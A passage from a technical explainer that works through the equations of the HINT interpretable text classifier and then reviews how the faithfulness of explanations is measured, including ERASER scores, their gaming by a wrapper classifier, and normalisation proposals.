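If each vector had only two numbers, r′ = (0.6, 0.2) and s = (0.5, 0.4) would give a penalty of 0.38. If s were (0.2, −0.6) instead, the vectors would be at right angles and the penalty would be zero.

Two vectors at right angles can still contain the same information. The vector (0.2, −0.6) is (0.6, 0.2) turned by 90 degrees, so anyone who knows one of them can work out the other. A context vector could therefore satisfy the penalty while encoding the sentence's whole topic. Training encourages the division into label-relevant words and topic words but does not guarantee it. Yan and colleagues write only that they hoped the branches would divide the work this way.

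Another regulariser applies to the topic vectors in the decoder matrix B, one for each topic. In its simple form, the penalty is zero when every vector has length one and every pair is at right angles. This should stop the model from learning, for example, five topics about acting.

The final version adds another aim. If very few reviewers mention some topic, the model has little evidence about what people think of it, and Yan and colleagues want such topics to count for less. They compute each topic's share g of a document by averaging the topic distributions of its sentences. Suppose sentences 2 and 3 have the distributions (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The shares in the short review are then 0.63 for the plot and 0.37 for acting. The final penalty pulls the product of the vectors for topics k and m towards this target, where the simple version had zero:

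0.5 / (gₖ × gₘ)

For the short review, the target is about 2.15. The shares of two topics can never multiply to more than 0.25, so the target is never below 2, and with 50 equally common topics it would be 1,250. A large positive product means that the vectors point in similar directions, so the formula as published makes topics more similar, especially rare ones. Yan and colleagues describe the formula as a balance between two aims and don't discuss this consequence. The trained topics may still be distinct, because the decoder can only rebuild different sentences from different vectors, and the penalty has a very small weight in training.

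### A graph of sentences

HINT next treats the document as a graph in which every sentence is a node and every pair of sentences has a link. An ordinary graph attention network learns the strength of each link from the contents of the nodes. HINT computes it from the topics. The similarity of two sentences is the inner product of their topic distributions, and softmax turns each sentence's similarities into edge weights:

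cᵢⱼ = zᵢ · zⱼ

eᵢⱼ = exp(cᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(cᵢₖ)

Every sentence then receives a new vector, which is a weighted mixture of all the context vectors:

s′ᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ eᵢⱼ W sⱼ)

W is another learned matrix. The document vector is the plain average of the new sentence vectors, and the classifier turns it into class probabilities.

In the short review, sentence 1 has a similarity of 0.82 with itself, 0.26 with sentence 2 and 0.74 with sentence 3. The similarity with sentence 2, for example, is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The exponentials of the three similarities are 2.27, 1.30 and 2.10, which add up to 5.66. Dividing each by this sum gives edge weights of 0.40, 0.23 and 0.37. The table gives the weights for all three sentences, with each sentence counted as one of its own neighbours.

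| New vector for | Weight of sentence 1 | Weight of sentence 2 | Weight of sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The two sentences about the plot draw more on each other than on the sentence about acting. Sentence 3 even draws slightly more on sentence 1 than on itself, because sentence 1 is more purely about the plot.

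The bottom row matters most for the prediction. Leaving ReLU aside, it shows how much of each original context vector ends up in the document vector. Without topics, each sentence's share would be 0.33, and the topics change these shares by about three percentage points at most.

### How far topics can steer the prediction

This effect is mild in general, not only in this example. The entries of a topic distribution lie between zero and one and add up to one, so the inner product of two distributions also lies between zero and one. Its exponential therefore lies between 1 and e, or about 2.72. Since all the weights in a row have the same denominator, none can be more than 2.72 times as large as another. Yan and colleagues do not mention this limit, but it follows from their equations.

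HINT reads at most ten sentences of a review. Suppose nine were entirely about the plot and one entirely about the acting, the sharpest division possible. The acting sentence would supply 5.9% of the document vector and each plot sentence 10.5%, compared with 10% each if topics played no part. Even in this extreme case, the sentence on a different topic would keep more than half of its normal influence.

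Real topic distributions are probably less sharp than that. Suppose there are 50 topics and each sentence has a probability of 0.3 for its main topic, with the rest split equally among the other 49. Two sentences with the same main topic then have a similarity of 0.10, and two with different main topics have 0.02. The exponentials differ by less than 9%, so the weights would be nearly equal.

If the topic of sentence 1 changed from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), its share of the document vector would stay at 0.35. The share of sentence 2 would rise from 0.30 to 0.34, and that of sentence 3 would fall from 0.34 to 0.30. A shift like this could change a close decision but would rarely reverse a clear one. This fits the finding that removing the graph layer hardly changed accuracy on film reviews.

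The limit of 2.72 holds for the equations as published. If an implementation multiplied the similarities by 5 before applying softmax, the limit would rise to 148 and topics could dominate the mixture. Neither the main text nor the appendix includes such a factor.

### How the losses fit together

Training adjusts both branches, the graph and the classifier at the same time. Written so that lower is better, the total loss is:

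topic loss = −(evidence lower bound) + 0.05 × R₁ + 0.01 × R₂

total loss = 0.001 × topic loss + 1 × classification loss

R₂ is the penalty on the topic vectors, and the classification loss is the usual negative log probability of the correct class. Yan and colleagues print the lower bound with a plus sign, although they maximise the bound and minimise the loss. Minimising the formula as printed would reward bad reconstructions, so the sign is almost certainly a mistake.

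The factor of 0.001 heavily favours classification. After both multiplications, the weight of R₁ is 0.00005 and that of R₂ is 0.00001. How much this matters also depends on the size of the terms, which the paper doesn't report, and on the training algorithm. Yan and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's adjustment by the recent size of its gradient. The decoder matrix B gets gradients only from the topic loss, so the small factor largely cancels out and B can learn at almost full speed. The encoder matrix A also gets gradients from the classification loss, because it influences the edge weights, so the factor of 0.001 does reduce the topic loss's influence on A.

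As a result, the topics are not strictly independent of the labels. Yan and colleagues describe them as shared across documents regardless of class, and the evidence lower bound does not use the labels. But the published equations allow the classification loss to reshape the topics. One topic in their main example is named "Awful movie", which expresses an opinion more than it describes a subject.

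### Where the main text and the appendix differ

The paper describes the architecture twice, and the descriptions don't match.

| Part of HINT | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the word vectors that attention compares with γ | 150 | 200 |
| Topic weights of words | Computed from each word's own embedding | Computed by comparing each word with ω, which comes from a TF-IDF average |
| Input to the autoencoder | The β-weighted sum r | The β-weighted sum in the prose, the TF-IDF average in the table |
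| Starting vector of a graph node | The context vector s | A version of s reduced from 300 to 50 numbers by two extra layers |
| Classifier | Softmax applied directly to the document vector | Two further layers, then softmax |

The appendix is more likely than the main text to describe how the working model computes word weights. Its formula gives each word a single weight β between zero and one, which fits Yan and colleagues' treatment of β as a probability. The main text's formula gives each word one number per topic, and those numbers can be negative or greater than one.

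However, its version can also limit how much the weights β in a sentence differ. Because ω comes out of a softmax, its 300 entries are positive and add up to one, so comparing ω with a word's embedding gives a weighted average of the embedding's numbers. If none of those numbers is above 1, the average is at most 1, and ReLU makes it at least 0. The weights can then again differ by no more than a factor of 2.72. "Plot" could get at most about 40% of the weight in a five-word sentence, and the topic words would stand out less clearly than the highlighting suggests.

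In the appendix, each graph node is a vector of 50 numbers, but the classifier's first layer takes vectors of 300. The graph step may enlarge the vectors again, or one of the two sizes may be wrong.

The disagreement about the autoencoder's input matters more for the explanations. If the topic distribution is computed from the TF-IDF average, as in the appendix's table, β doesn't affect it, and the highlighted topic words would play no part in the prediction. The main text and the prose of the appendix both use β, so the table is probably wrong. Only by checking the released code can we tell which version produced the published results.

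### What the reader sees

Yan and colleagues illustrate HINT's explanations with a negative, six-sentence IMDB review. The table summarises each sentence and gives HINT's output for it.

| Sentence | Label-relevant words | Topic words | Polarity | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bad production and editing | worst | production, editing | strongly negative | Awful movie |
| 2. Actors forget their lines | talking, skips | actors, lines, frames | negative | Actor performance |
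| 3. A heroine shot in the chest limps | shot | chest, limping | neutral | Injury |
| 4. There is no real plot | primitive | nuclear bomb, war | negative | Inconsistent plot |
| 5. A hang-glider appears | dumbest | moment | negative | Inconsistent plot |
| 6. The film is a mess | confusing, insipid | mess | strongly negative | Awful movie |

At the document level, HINT groups the sentences by topic and shows each topic as a word cloud. More important topics have larger clouds, and a coloured bar shows each topic's polarity.

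Some details of this output are odd. In sentence 4, the reviewer calls the plot non-existent, but the label-relevant word is "primitive", which describes a bomb in the story. "Plot" appears in the sentence but isn't one of its topic words. "Talking" doesn't appear in sentence 2 as printed, so the illustration can't be an exact record of the model's output for that text.

### Which parts lie on the path to the prediction?

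An element of an explanation is on the path to the prediction if the model uses it to compute the class probabilities, so that changing it could change them. The dispute over attention weights showed that being on the path doesn't make an explanation faithful. But an element off the path can't directly be a reason for the prediction and can at most agree with the reason.

| Part of the explanation | How HINT obtains it | On the path? |
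|---|---|---|
| Label-relevant words | Largest weights α | Yes |
| Topic words in a sentence | Largest weights β | Yes, but only through the edge weights |
| Word list for a topic | Encoder matrix A and the word embeddings | The matrix is, the shortened list is not |
| Topic of a sentence | Largest entry of z | The whole distribution is, the choice of one topic is not |
| Polarity of a sentence | Context vector passed through the classifier | No |
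| Groups of sentences | Sentences with similar topics | No |
| Name of a topic | A person or a key-phrase program | No |

The weights α that mark label-relevant words determine the context vectors, which supply all the content that reaches the classifier. The highlighted words are therefore as good an explanation as those that HAN highlights, but they have the same weaknesses. Each weight applies to a vector that also contains information from other words, and it doesn't show polarity.

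**Topic words** have a large β, which means they strongly influence their sentence's topic distribution. Because β applies to plain embeddings, that influence belongs to the word alone, and in this respect topic words are a cleaner explanation than label-relevant words. But they explain the topic distribution, which can adjust the mixture of sentences only within the narrow limits set out above. Replacing "plot" would also change the context vector of sentence 1 through the BiLSTM, and that could easily affect the prediction more.

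**Word lists.** To describe a topic, HINT scores every word in the vocabulary by multiplying its embedding by the topic's part of the encoder matrix A, then keeps the ten words with the highest scores. In the earlier example, "plot" scored 6 for the plot topic. A sentence's score for a topic, before softmax, is the sum of its words' scores for that topic, each multiplied by β, plus a constant.

The ten words listed for a topic describe it only approximately, because the vocabulary has 15,000 words and a sentence can belong to the topic without containing any of the ten. A word can also score highly for several topics, which makes it of little use for telling them apart.

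Yan and colleagues are also inconsistent about where these lists come from. When describing the method, they take the lists from the encoder matrix and note that the decoder matrix would work as well because the two are symmetrical, but when describing the results, they use the decoder matrix. The equations do not force the two matrices to match. Because the decoder only rebuilds sentences during training, a list taken from it would describe something that plays no part in classifying a new review.

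HINT shows only the most probable topic for each sentence. For a distribution such as (0.9, 0.1), this omits little. With 50 topics, the most probable one might have a probability of only 0.3, and the edge weights would depend mostly on the other topics. Showing a single topic would then make the sentence's topic seem much more certain than it is in the model.

### How HINT decides that a sentence is negative

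To get the polarity of a sentence, Yan and colleagues feed its context vector sᵢ to the classifier in place of the document vector. HINT does not calculate these polarities before its prediction or combine them to make it.

Using the classifier to score context vectors is reasonable, because it is trained to score document vectors, which are mixtures of the sentences. But there's no guarantee that it scores context vectors sensibly, because they skip the matrix W and the ReLU step. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the classifier is trained only on vectors without them, while context vectors come from a BiLSTM and normally contain many.

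A small change, passing ReLU(W sᵢ) to the classifier, would bring the polarity closer to the model's real behaviour. ReLU(W sᵢ) is the document vector for a review with just one sentence, where the only edge weight is 1, so the result would be exactly the prediction HINT makes for that sentence on its own. With the appendix's architecture, the vector would first go through the two extra layers.

Even those polarities would not add up to the document's prediction, because a feature that matters when a sentence is processed alone can disappear when the graph combines sentences. Suppose a review has two sentences with the same topic distribution, so that all the edge weights are 0.5. After multiplication by W, one feature is 2 in the first sentence and −2 in the second. In the graph, the two values cancel out before ReLU, so the document vector contains 0 for that feature. If HINT processed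 the sentences separately, ReLU would give 2 for the first and 0 for the second, with an average of 1.

If the model had no ReLU and a linear classifier, this difficulty would vanish. The document's score would be the sum of the sentence scores multiplied by their shares. With invented scores of 3, −2 and 1 for "negative", the short review would get:

0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × (−2) + 0.34 × 1 = 0.79

A reader could then see exactly how much the praise for the leads reduced the score. HINT uses a more flexible classifier but loses this exactness, and its sentence polarities are best understood as the results of a related calculation.

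### Grouping the sentences

The document-level explanation combines the topics and the polarities, so it has the problems of both. HINT also never uses the groups it displays. In the example review, it shows sentences 4 and 5 as a group about the plot, but the graph mixed all six sentences into every new vector.

For a shorter display, Yan and colleagues find the most probable topic of each sentence and show the one that occurs most often. They also show a contrasting topic, the one least similar to the first. As they describe it, the contrasting topic need not be important in the document. The word clouds for this display use only words from the document.

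The names of the topics come from outside the model. In the six-sentence example, Yan and colleagues chose "Inconsistent plot" and the other names themselves. They also have an automatic method, which finds the sentence most closely associated with a topic and uses a standard program to extract a key phrase from it. This removes the human choice but ties the name to one sentence, so a topic that covers plots in general could get a phrase about a caveman war as its name.

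Yan and colleagues apply the automatic names to a four-sentence review of a documentary about the 1993 siege near Waco, Texas. The reviewer calls the film eye-opening in the first sentence, reports in the second that 76 people died, and asks in the other two who was to blame. HINT labels the first topic positive and the other two negative. It predicts that the review is positive because, Yan and colleagues explain, the positive topic was the most prominent.

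The edge weights make this explanation unlikely. If every sentence belonged entirely to its own group, the first sentence would supply about 23% of the document vector, slightly less than an equal share. If the other three sentences were each half about the first topic, the first sentence's share would still be only about 29%. The positive prediction must therefore depend largely on what the context vectors contain. "Eye-opening" may be stronger evidence of the reviewer's opinion than a report of deaths, which is grim but isn't a criticism of the film.

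## How is the faithfulness of an explanation measured?

HINT's equations made it possible to check the explanation for the Waco review by arithmetic, but few models are simple enough for that. Researchers usually remove the words that an explanation names, run the model again and record how much the prediction changes. The two standard scores based on this method come from the ERASER benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues.

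### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Both scores start from the probability that the model gives its predicted class when it reads the full text:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a whole film review, 0.55 for the review without the rationale and 0.84 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the rationale, 0.35, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only the rationale, 0.06. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depended on those words, and low sufficiency, because it depended on little else. If comprehensiveness is negative, removing the supposed reason for the prediction made the model more confident in it.

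Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of choosing a rationale, so evaluators must decide how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues do this in two ways. The first is to remove as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset. The second is to repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For example, if the probability fell by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.58, the AOPC would be 0.25.

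A score of 0.25 is hard to interpret on its own, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings of the words for comparison. The table gives their results for one BERT-based classifier of film reviews.

| Ranking of the words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Gradients | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Attention | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.33 |

All three methods beat random rankings, but even LIME's comprehensiveness is modest. A long review often repeats its verdict, so plenty of evidence may remain after the removal. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim their scores are the best, and they say how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

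### Text unlike the training data

Removing "dreadful" from sentence 3 of the film review leaves the incomplete sentence "But the plot is simply". If the probability of "negative" then falls, the reason may be that the model relied on "dreadful", or just that the sentence is now incomplete. Researchers call such a text out-of-distribution, meaning that it doesn't resemble the data the model was trained on.

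In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) say this objection needs a better argument. They point out that for one particular trained model, the cause of the fall is clear, because only the words changed. Their own worry is that the model was never trained on text with words removed, so its response depends partly on accidents such as the network's random starting values. In their example, a BERT classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To "remove" a word, the test replaces it with a placeholder that never appeared in the dictionary. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for the placeholder, which it did not learn from the sentiment data. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model has learned, but these scores do so only partly.

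Hase and colleagues measured how much the method of removing words matters. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two datasets, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five ways. With BERT on short film-review texts, replacing the removed words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the placeholder. The same words were missing in both cases, so the same explanation could get different scores in two studies just because they filled the gaps differently.

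Hase and colleagues address this problem by adding cut-up texts to the training data. Each text gets a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. Accuracy on whole texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on cut-up texts rose by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness dropped sharply. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's score fell from 0.52 to 0.36. The score of their own search method, which tries many subsets of words and keeps the best-scoring one, fell from 0.73 to 0.48.

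They conclude that the original scores were inflated, since it is easier to find words whose removal sends a probability to zero when the model has never seen cut-up text. That's plausible, but the scores could also have dropped because a model trained on fragments learns to use whatever evidence is left. Removing any one part of the evidence should then matter less.

A test older than Hase and colleagues' proposal also uses retraining. It deletes the most important words from the entire dataset, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, object that the retrained model is not the one people wanted to explain. Hase and colleagues' remedy avoids this problem if people then use the model trained on fragments, but it can't help with a classifier already in use.

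### Better scores for the same explanation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hsia and colleagues showed how easily this can happen with ERASER's scores by putting a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. Inside the wrapper, a second BERT model learned to recognise whether an input was a complete text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed. The wrapper sent complete texts to the original classifier, so the predictions and explanations for them stayed the same. It gave the predicted class a probability of 1 when the input was a rationale alone and 0 when the rationale had been removed.

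In the worked example above, this would raise comprehensiveness from 0.35 to 0.90 and improve sufficiency from 0.06 to −0.10. These are the best possible scores for a model that gives the full text a probability of 0.90.

When the rationale was a tenth of the words in a film review, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. It even raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65. LIME, the best method without the wrapper, scored 0.38. Sufficiency changed much less on this dataset because the original classifier was already confident when given only the rationales.

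A classifier trained on rationales and leftover texts to improve these scores could learn to behave like such a wrapper without anyone intending it. Brinner and Zarrieß's 2025 method has some protection against this because its classifier learns only from complete texts.

### Why scores from different models are hard to compare

Comprehensiveness also depends on how a model combines its evidence. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to one. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in model A, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in model B. Because the models only add, their weights explain the outputs perfectly. The table shows how far each output has fallen after each input is removed, starting with the most important.

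| Inputs removed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are exactly right, yet model B's gets a better score because B relies mostly on one input. The score also depends on how inputs interact. If a model needs only one of two words, such as "dreadful" and "awful" in the same review, removing the first changes nothing, whereas if it needs both, removing either one removes the evidence. In two four-input models that differed only in this respect, the highest possible comprehensiveness was 0.60 for the first kind and 0.925 for the second.

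Real classifiers differ just as much. On very short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the model's own limits for that text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

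Both perfect explanations in the table then get a comprehensiveness of 1.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. An exact search tries every order in which the words could be removed, and a text of 12 words has 479 million orders. The practical version keeps only a few promising orders at each step. When it kept five, it took about a minute for a text of a hundred words, but news articles required it to keep a thousand.

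Edin and colleagues used twelve classifiers and eight explanation methods to test how normalisation affects rankings. Within one model, the ranking of the methods stayed much the same, with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.81 on the longer texts in all five datasets. The ranking of the models changed far more, with a τ of 0.47 for sufficiency on Yelp reviews, 0.43 for sufficiency on short film-review texts, and 0.25 for comprehensiveness on news.

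This problem affects every comparison between self-explaining classifiers because each design is a different model, whereas a researcher can apply LIME and gradients to the same model. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies with such comparisons, including those by Chen and Ji on VMASK and by Resck and co-authors. The same criticism applies to the large lead in comprehensiveness that Brinner and Zarrieß's method had over the two-player design. Without knowing each model's limits, we can't tell how much of that lead comes from better explanations.

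Other corrections need less computation. One uses the model's output for an empty text as the lower limit. If that output is 0.50 in the worked case, the largest expected fall is 0.40. Comprehensiveness becomes 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.88, and sufficiency becomes 1 − 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.85, with higher now better for both. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) also divides each score by that of a random explanation, so a score above one is better than chance. Neither correction finds the model's real limits. The out-of-distribution problem also remains under all of these corrections, including the one by Edin and colleagues, because the limits and baselines also come from texts with parts removed.

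### Removing words only partly

Two explanations can select the same words but differ on which matters most. ERASER's scores for a fixed rationale don't reflect this difference, because ERASER removes every selected word completely. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) instead uses a test that changes every word in proportion to its importance.

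For example, an explanation might give "dreadful" an importance of 0.8 and "the" 0.05, where each word's embedding has 300 numbers. For soft sufficiency, the test keeps each number with a probability equal to the word's importance and sets the rest to zero. This leaves about 240 numbers for "dreadful" and 15 for "the". For soft comprehensiveness, the word's importance is instead the probability of setting each number to zero, which leaves about 60 for "dreadful" and 285 for "the". Both scores compare the model's output for the altered text with its output for the original, as before.

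Zhao and Aletras judged the metrics themselves by their diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a metric gives a real explanation a better score than a random one. They tested five explanation methods on four datasets. Diagnosticity was 52.9% for soft comprehensiveness and 39.4% for the ordinary version. It was 46.2% for soft sufficiency and 34.9% for ordinary sufficiency.

The soft versions do clearly better on this measure, but random guessing would score 50%. Ties may partly explain the poor result, because the formulas turn negative differences into zero and a tie counts as a failure. Diagnosticity also assumes that real explanation methods are more faithful than random scores, which is part of what a faithfulness metric should establish. Embeddings full of zeros aren't natural input either, although Zhao and Aletras expect the model to handle them better than missing words.

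The choice between hard and soft tests can reverse a conclusion. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both for ten versions of a BERT hate-speech classifier. One version had the worst hard sufficiency of the ten, at 0.293, and the best soft sufficiency, at 0.092. The version with the best hard score ranked eighth on the soft one. The scores come from different models and are not normalised by their limits, so it is hard to say which ranking is more trustworthy.

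### Tests with a known answer

A more direct way to check a metric is to test it where the right explanation is known. For example, the explanations for the additive models of Edin and colleagues were perfect, so a metric that measured only faithfulness should have given both the same score, but comprehensiveness did not. By contrast, the random words in the experiment by Hsia and colleagues had nothing to do with the classifier, but still scored 0.65.

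*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* cites Zaman and Srivastava (2025) on whether faithfulness metrics can identify good explanations. For text classifiers, researchers could test a metric by planting a clue. For example, they could add the word "Tuesday" to most negative reviews in the training data and confirm that the trained model relies on it. The metric should then score an explanation that names "Tuesday" higher than one that names "dreadful". However, a model with one obvious shortcut is simpler than most real classifiers, so a metric could pass this test and still fail on ordinary reviews.

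### What does sufficiency capture?

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, asked whether a good (low) sufficiency score means that a rationale is informative. Their rationales were passages that people had marked in six datasets, on subjects such as hate speech, film reviews and arguments. They trained four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters, three times on each task. If a low score means an informative rationale, models should learn more from rationales with low scores. They tested this by training models to direct their attention to the marked words. They also trained models to find the marked words, which should be easier when those words stand out as evidence.

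The results supported neither expectation. Across the six datasets, BERT's benefit from the attention training correlated with sufficiency in the expected direction (−0.49), but with so few datasets this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none, and the ability to find the marked words was unrelated to sufficiency.

For individual texts, the pattern was sometimes reversed. Attention training helped BERT most at detecting arguments on unfamiliar topics. On that task, the trained model correctly classified 95% of texts in the tenth with the highest sufficiency scores, where the rationale alone was supposedly least adequate, and 33% in the tenth with the lowest. On a hate-speech task where the training didn't help, the figures were 69% and 54%.

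Part of this pattern follows from how Kamp and colleagues calculate the score. They subtract probabilities of the correct class, even when the model predicted another class. A score above 0.50 is possible only if the full text gives the correct class a probability above 0.50, so with two classes the prediction must be right. Similarly, a score below −0.50 requires a wrong prediction. They found exactly these thresholds in BERT's results on arguments.

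Sufficiency compares the classifier's prediction from the rationale alone with its prediction from the full text, so the rest of the text affects the score as much as the rationale does. Suppose two reviews both contain "dreadful", which on its own gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. One review also contains a lot of praise, which lowers the probability for the full text to 0.70, so sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20. The other is hostile throughout and its full text gets 0.98, so sufficiency is 0.08, even though "dreadful" is equally strong evidence in both. Kamp and colleagues therefore suggest renaming the score "contextual impact".

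Since people chose these rationales, the study doesn't test whether sufficiency can detect a model's unfaithful explanations. But it gives good reason not to treat a low sufficiency score as proof of a strong rationale.

### When the model sees only its rationale

Sufficiency is even less informative for the selector-and-predictor design of Lei and colleagues. Its predictor receives only the rationale, so giving it the same rationale again produces the same probability. Sufficiency is therefore exactly zero, a perfect score, whatever the selector chose, even for the model that judged a beer's appearance by a full stop.

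DeYoung and colleagues call models of this kind "inherently faithful" and report only how well they agree with people, which does not test the selector's choice. Running the rationale through the whole model again would be a slightly different test, because the selector might keep fewer words the second time. A nonzero score would then show that the selector's choice depends on the surrounding text.

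Comprehensiveness is more useful here because the selector has to choose again from what is left. If it picks a full stop from another sentence, the prediction stays the same and comprehensiveness is close to zero, which is a warning. But the score would also be close to zero if the selector had kept "dreadful" and could choose "awful" next, so a low score can't show whether the selector is using a covert code or the review repeats itself.

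A test called EVAL-X addresses covert codes. It trains a separate classifier to predict the true labels of texts with randomly hidden words, then uses that classifier to predict the label from the rationale. Because this classifier wasn't trained with the selector, it should not be able to infer the label from a full stop used as a code.

Hsia and colleagues also found a way around EVAL-X, which can catch a meaningless code but still miss a justification chosen after the prediction. They let a classifier predict the label first, then picked the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten such words, the separate classifier was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews, which was within the ten-point drop they allowed before counting an explanation as a code. The words looked sensible, but they depended only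 on the predicted label and word counts, not on how the classifier had reached its prediction.

### Tests for sentences and topics

ERASER's formulas also work when the rationale is a sentence, and most of the benchmark's datasets have human rationales made of whole sentences. In related tests, Serrano and Smith set sentence weights to zero in HAN, and MExGen alters sentences to measure how much a language model's output changes. Text usually still reads normally with one sentence removed, so the out-of-distribution problem should be milder than when single words are removed.

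Topics are harder to remove. The shortened film review from the account of HINT shows why. This example uses the simplified version of HINT, with a linear classifier and no ReLU, and the three sentences keep their invented scores for "negative" of 3, −2 and 1. The table shows what different changes would do.

| Change | Probability of "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | |
| Delete sentence 1 (the plot is dreadful) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
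| Delete sentence 2 (the leads are warm and funny) | 0.88 | −0.19 |
| Delete sentence 3 (the second half doesn't follow) | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Delete both sentences about the plot | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Swap the plot and acting values in sentence 1's topic distribution | 0.66 | 0.03 |

**Deleting a sentence** can test its polarity as well as its importance. HINT would label sentence 2 positive, and removing it makes "negative" more likely. If the probability of "negative" had fallen instead, the label would be wrong. *Support-Contra Asymmetry* describes a similar check with words, using a large language model that sorts news by topic. A separate linear classifier identified which words supported the label and which counted against it. The language model's accuracy was 87.7% after words that counted against the label were removed, 85.4% after random removals, and 84.8% after supporting words were removed.

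However, the falls in the table combine two effects. Deleting sentence 1 removes a complaint, but it also raises the share of sentence 2 in the document vector from 0.30 to 0.50. A researcher could avoid most of this second effect by replacing sentence 1 with a neutral sentence about the same subject, such as "The plot concerns two brothers".

Deleting a topic's sentences gives a misleading measure of the topic's importance. The fall of 0.57 doesn't show that the plot topic is decisive, because the deletion also removes everything the reviewer thought of the plot. Deleting only the word "plot" doesn't isolate the topic either, because in HINT that word also affects the context vector of its sentence.

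**Setting a topic value by hand** isolates the topic's effect, because the words and their context vectors stay the same. The fall is then only 0.03, which is consistent with the narrow limits on HINT's edge weights. In Scholar, where the topics feed directly into the class score, the same kind of test can have a large effect. In the earlier example with three topics, setting the first topic to zero and rescaling the other two would lower the probability of "negative" from 0.67 to 0.17.

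Researchers who build models around named concepts already change the concepts' values by hand, which they call intervention. ERASER has no equivalent for learned topics. The HINT paper reports accuracy without the graph layer, which shows whether the layer is useful overall but not whether a topic influenced the prediction for a particular review.

A topic's name comes from outside the model, so it needs a separate test. If a topic named "plot" is about plots, replacing "plot" with "storyline" in a sentence should barely change the sentence's topic distribution, while replacing it with "soundtrack" should change it considerably. If both replacements have the same effect, the topic needs a different name.

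## How good are HINT's predictions and explanations?

Yan and colleagues report that HINT classifies documents slightly more accurately than eight other models and explains its decisions better than HAN and VMASK. The BERT model in the accuracy comparison is suspiciously weak. The evidence for the explanations is reasonable for HINT's lists of important words, thin for its treatment of sentences and mixed for its topics. All the evidence comes from the team that built HINT, but they have published their code so others can repeat the tests.

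### Accuracy on reviews and news

Yan and colleagues used three datasets. IMDB has 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, split equally between training and testing. They also took 160,000 Yelp reviews of doctors, dentists and other health services, though their search terms also brought in pet groomers and cannabis dispensaries. They kept only Yelp reviews with one or five stars, which makes the task easy, and even the weakest model got 94% right. The third dataset has about 53,000 *Guardian* articles in five classes, from sport (39%) to culture (5%). The table gives the percentage of test documents that HINT and five of its rivals classified correctly.

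| Model | IMDB | Yelp | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | 86.10 | 96.87 | 93.97 |
| VMASK with LSTM | 87.40 | 98.04 | 93.79 |
| BERT | 87.59 | 97.52 | 94.28 |
| HAN | 87.92 | 97.70 | 94.34 |
| VMASK with BERT | 88.23 | 98.10 | 94.49 |
| HINT | 89.11 | 98.42 | 95.38 |

HINT's lead over VMASK with BERT amounts to 220 more film reviews classified correctly out of 25,000, 64 more patient reviews out of 20,000 and 141 more articles out of 15,870. Yan and colleagues trained both models ten times and found the differences statistically significant on all three datasets, so the lead is unlikely to be due to lucky random starting points.

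They say that HINT's improvement is more prominent on the *Guardian* articles, which are by far the longest documents, but its lead in percentage points is the same there as on IMDB. HINT made 16% fewer errors than VMASK on the articles, 7% fewer on IMDB and 17% fewer on Yelp, which has the shortest documents. Document length doesn't seem to explain much of the improvement. HINT did well on small classes, and its precision on culture articles was nearly 8% higher than VMASK's.

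### Why did BERT do so badly?

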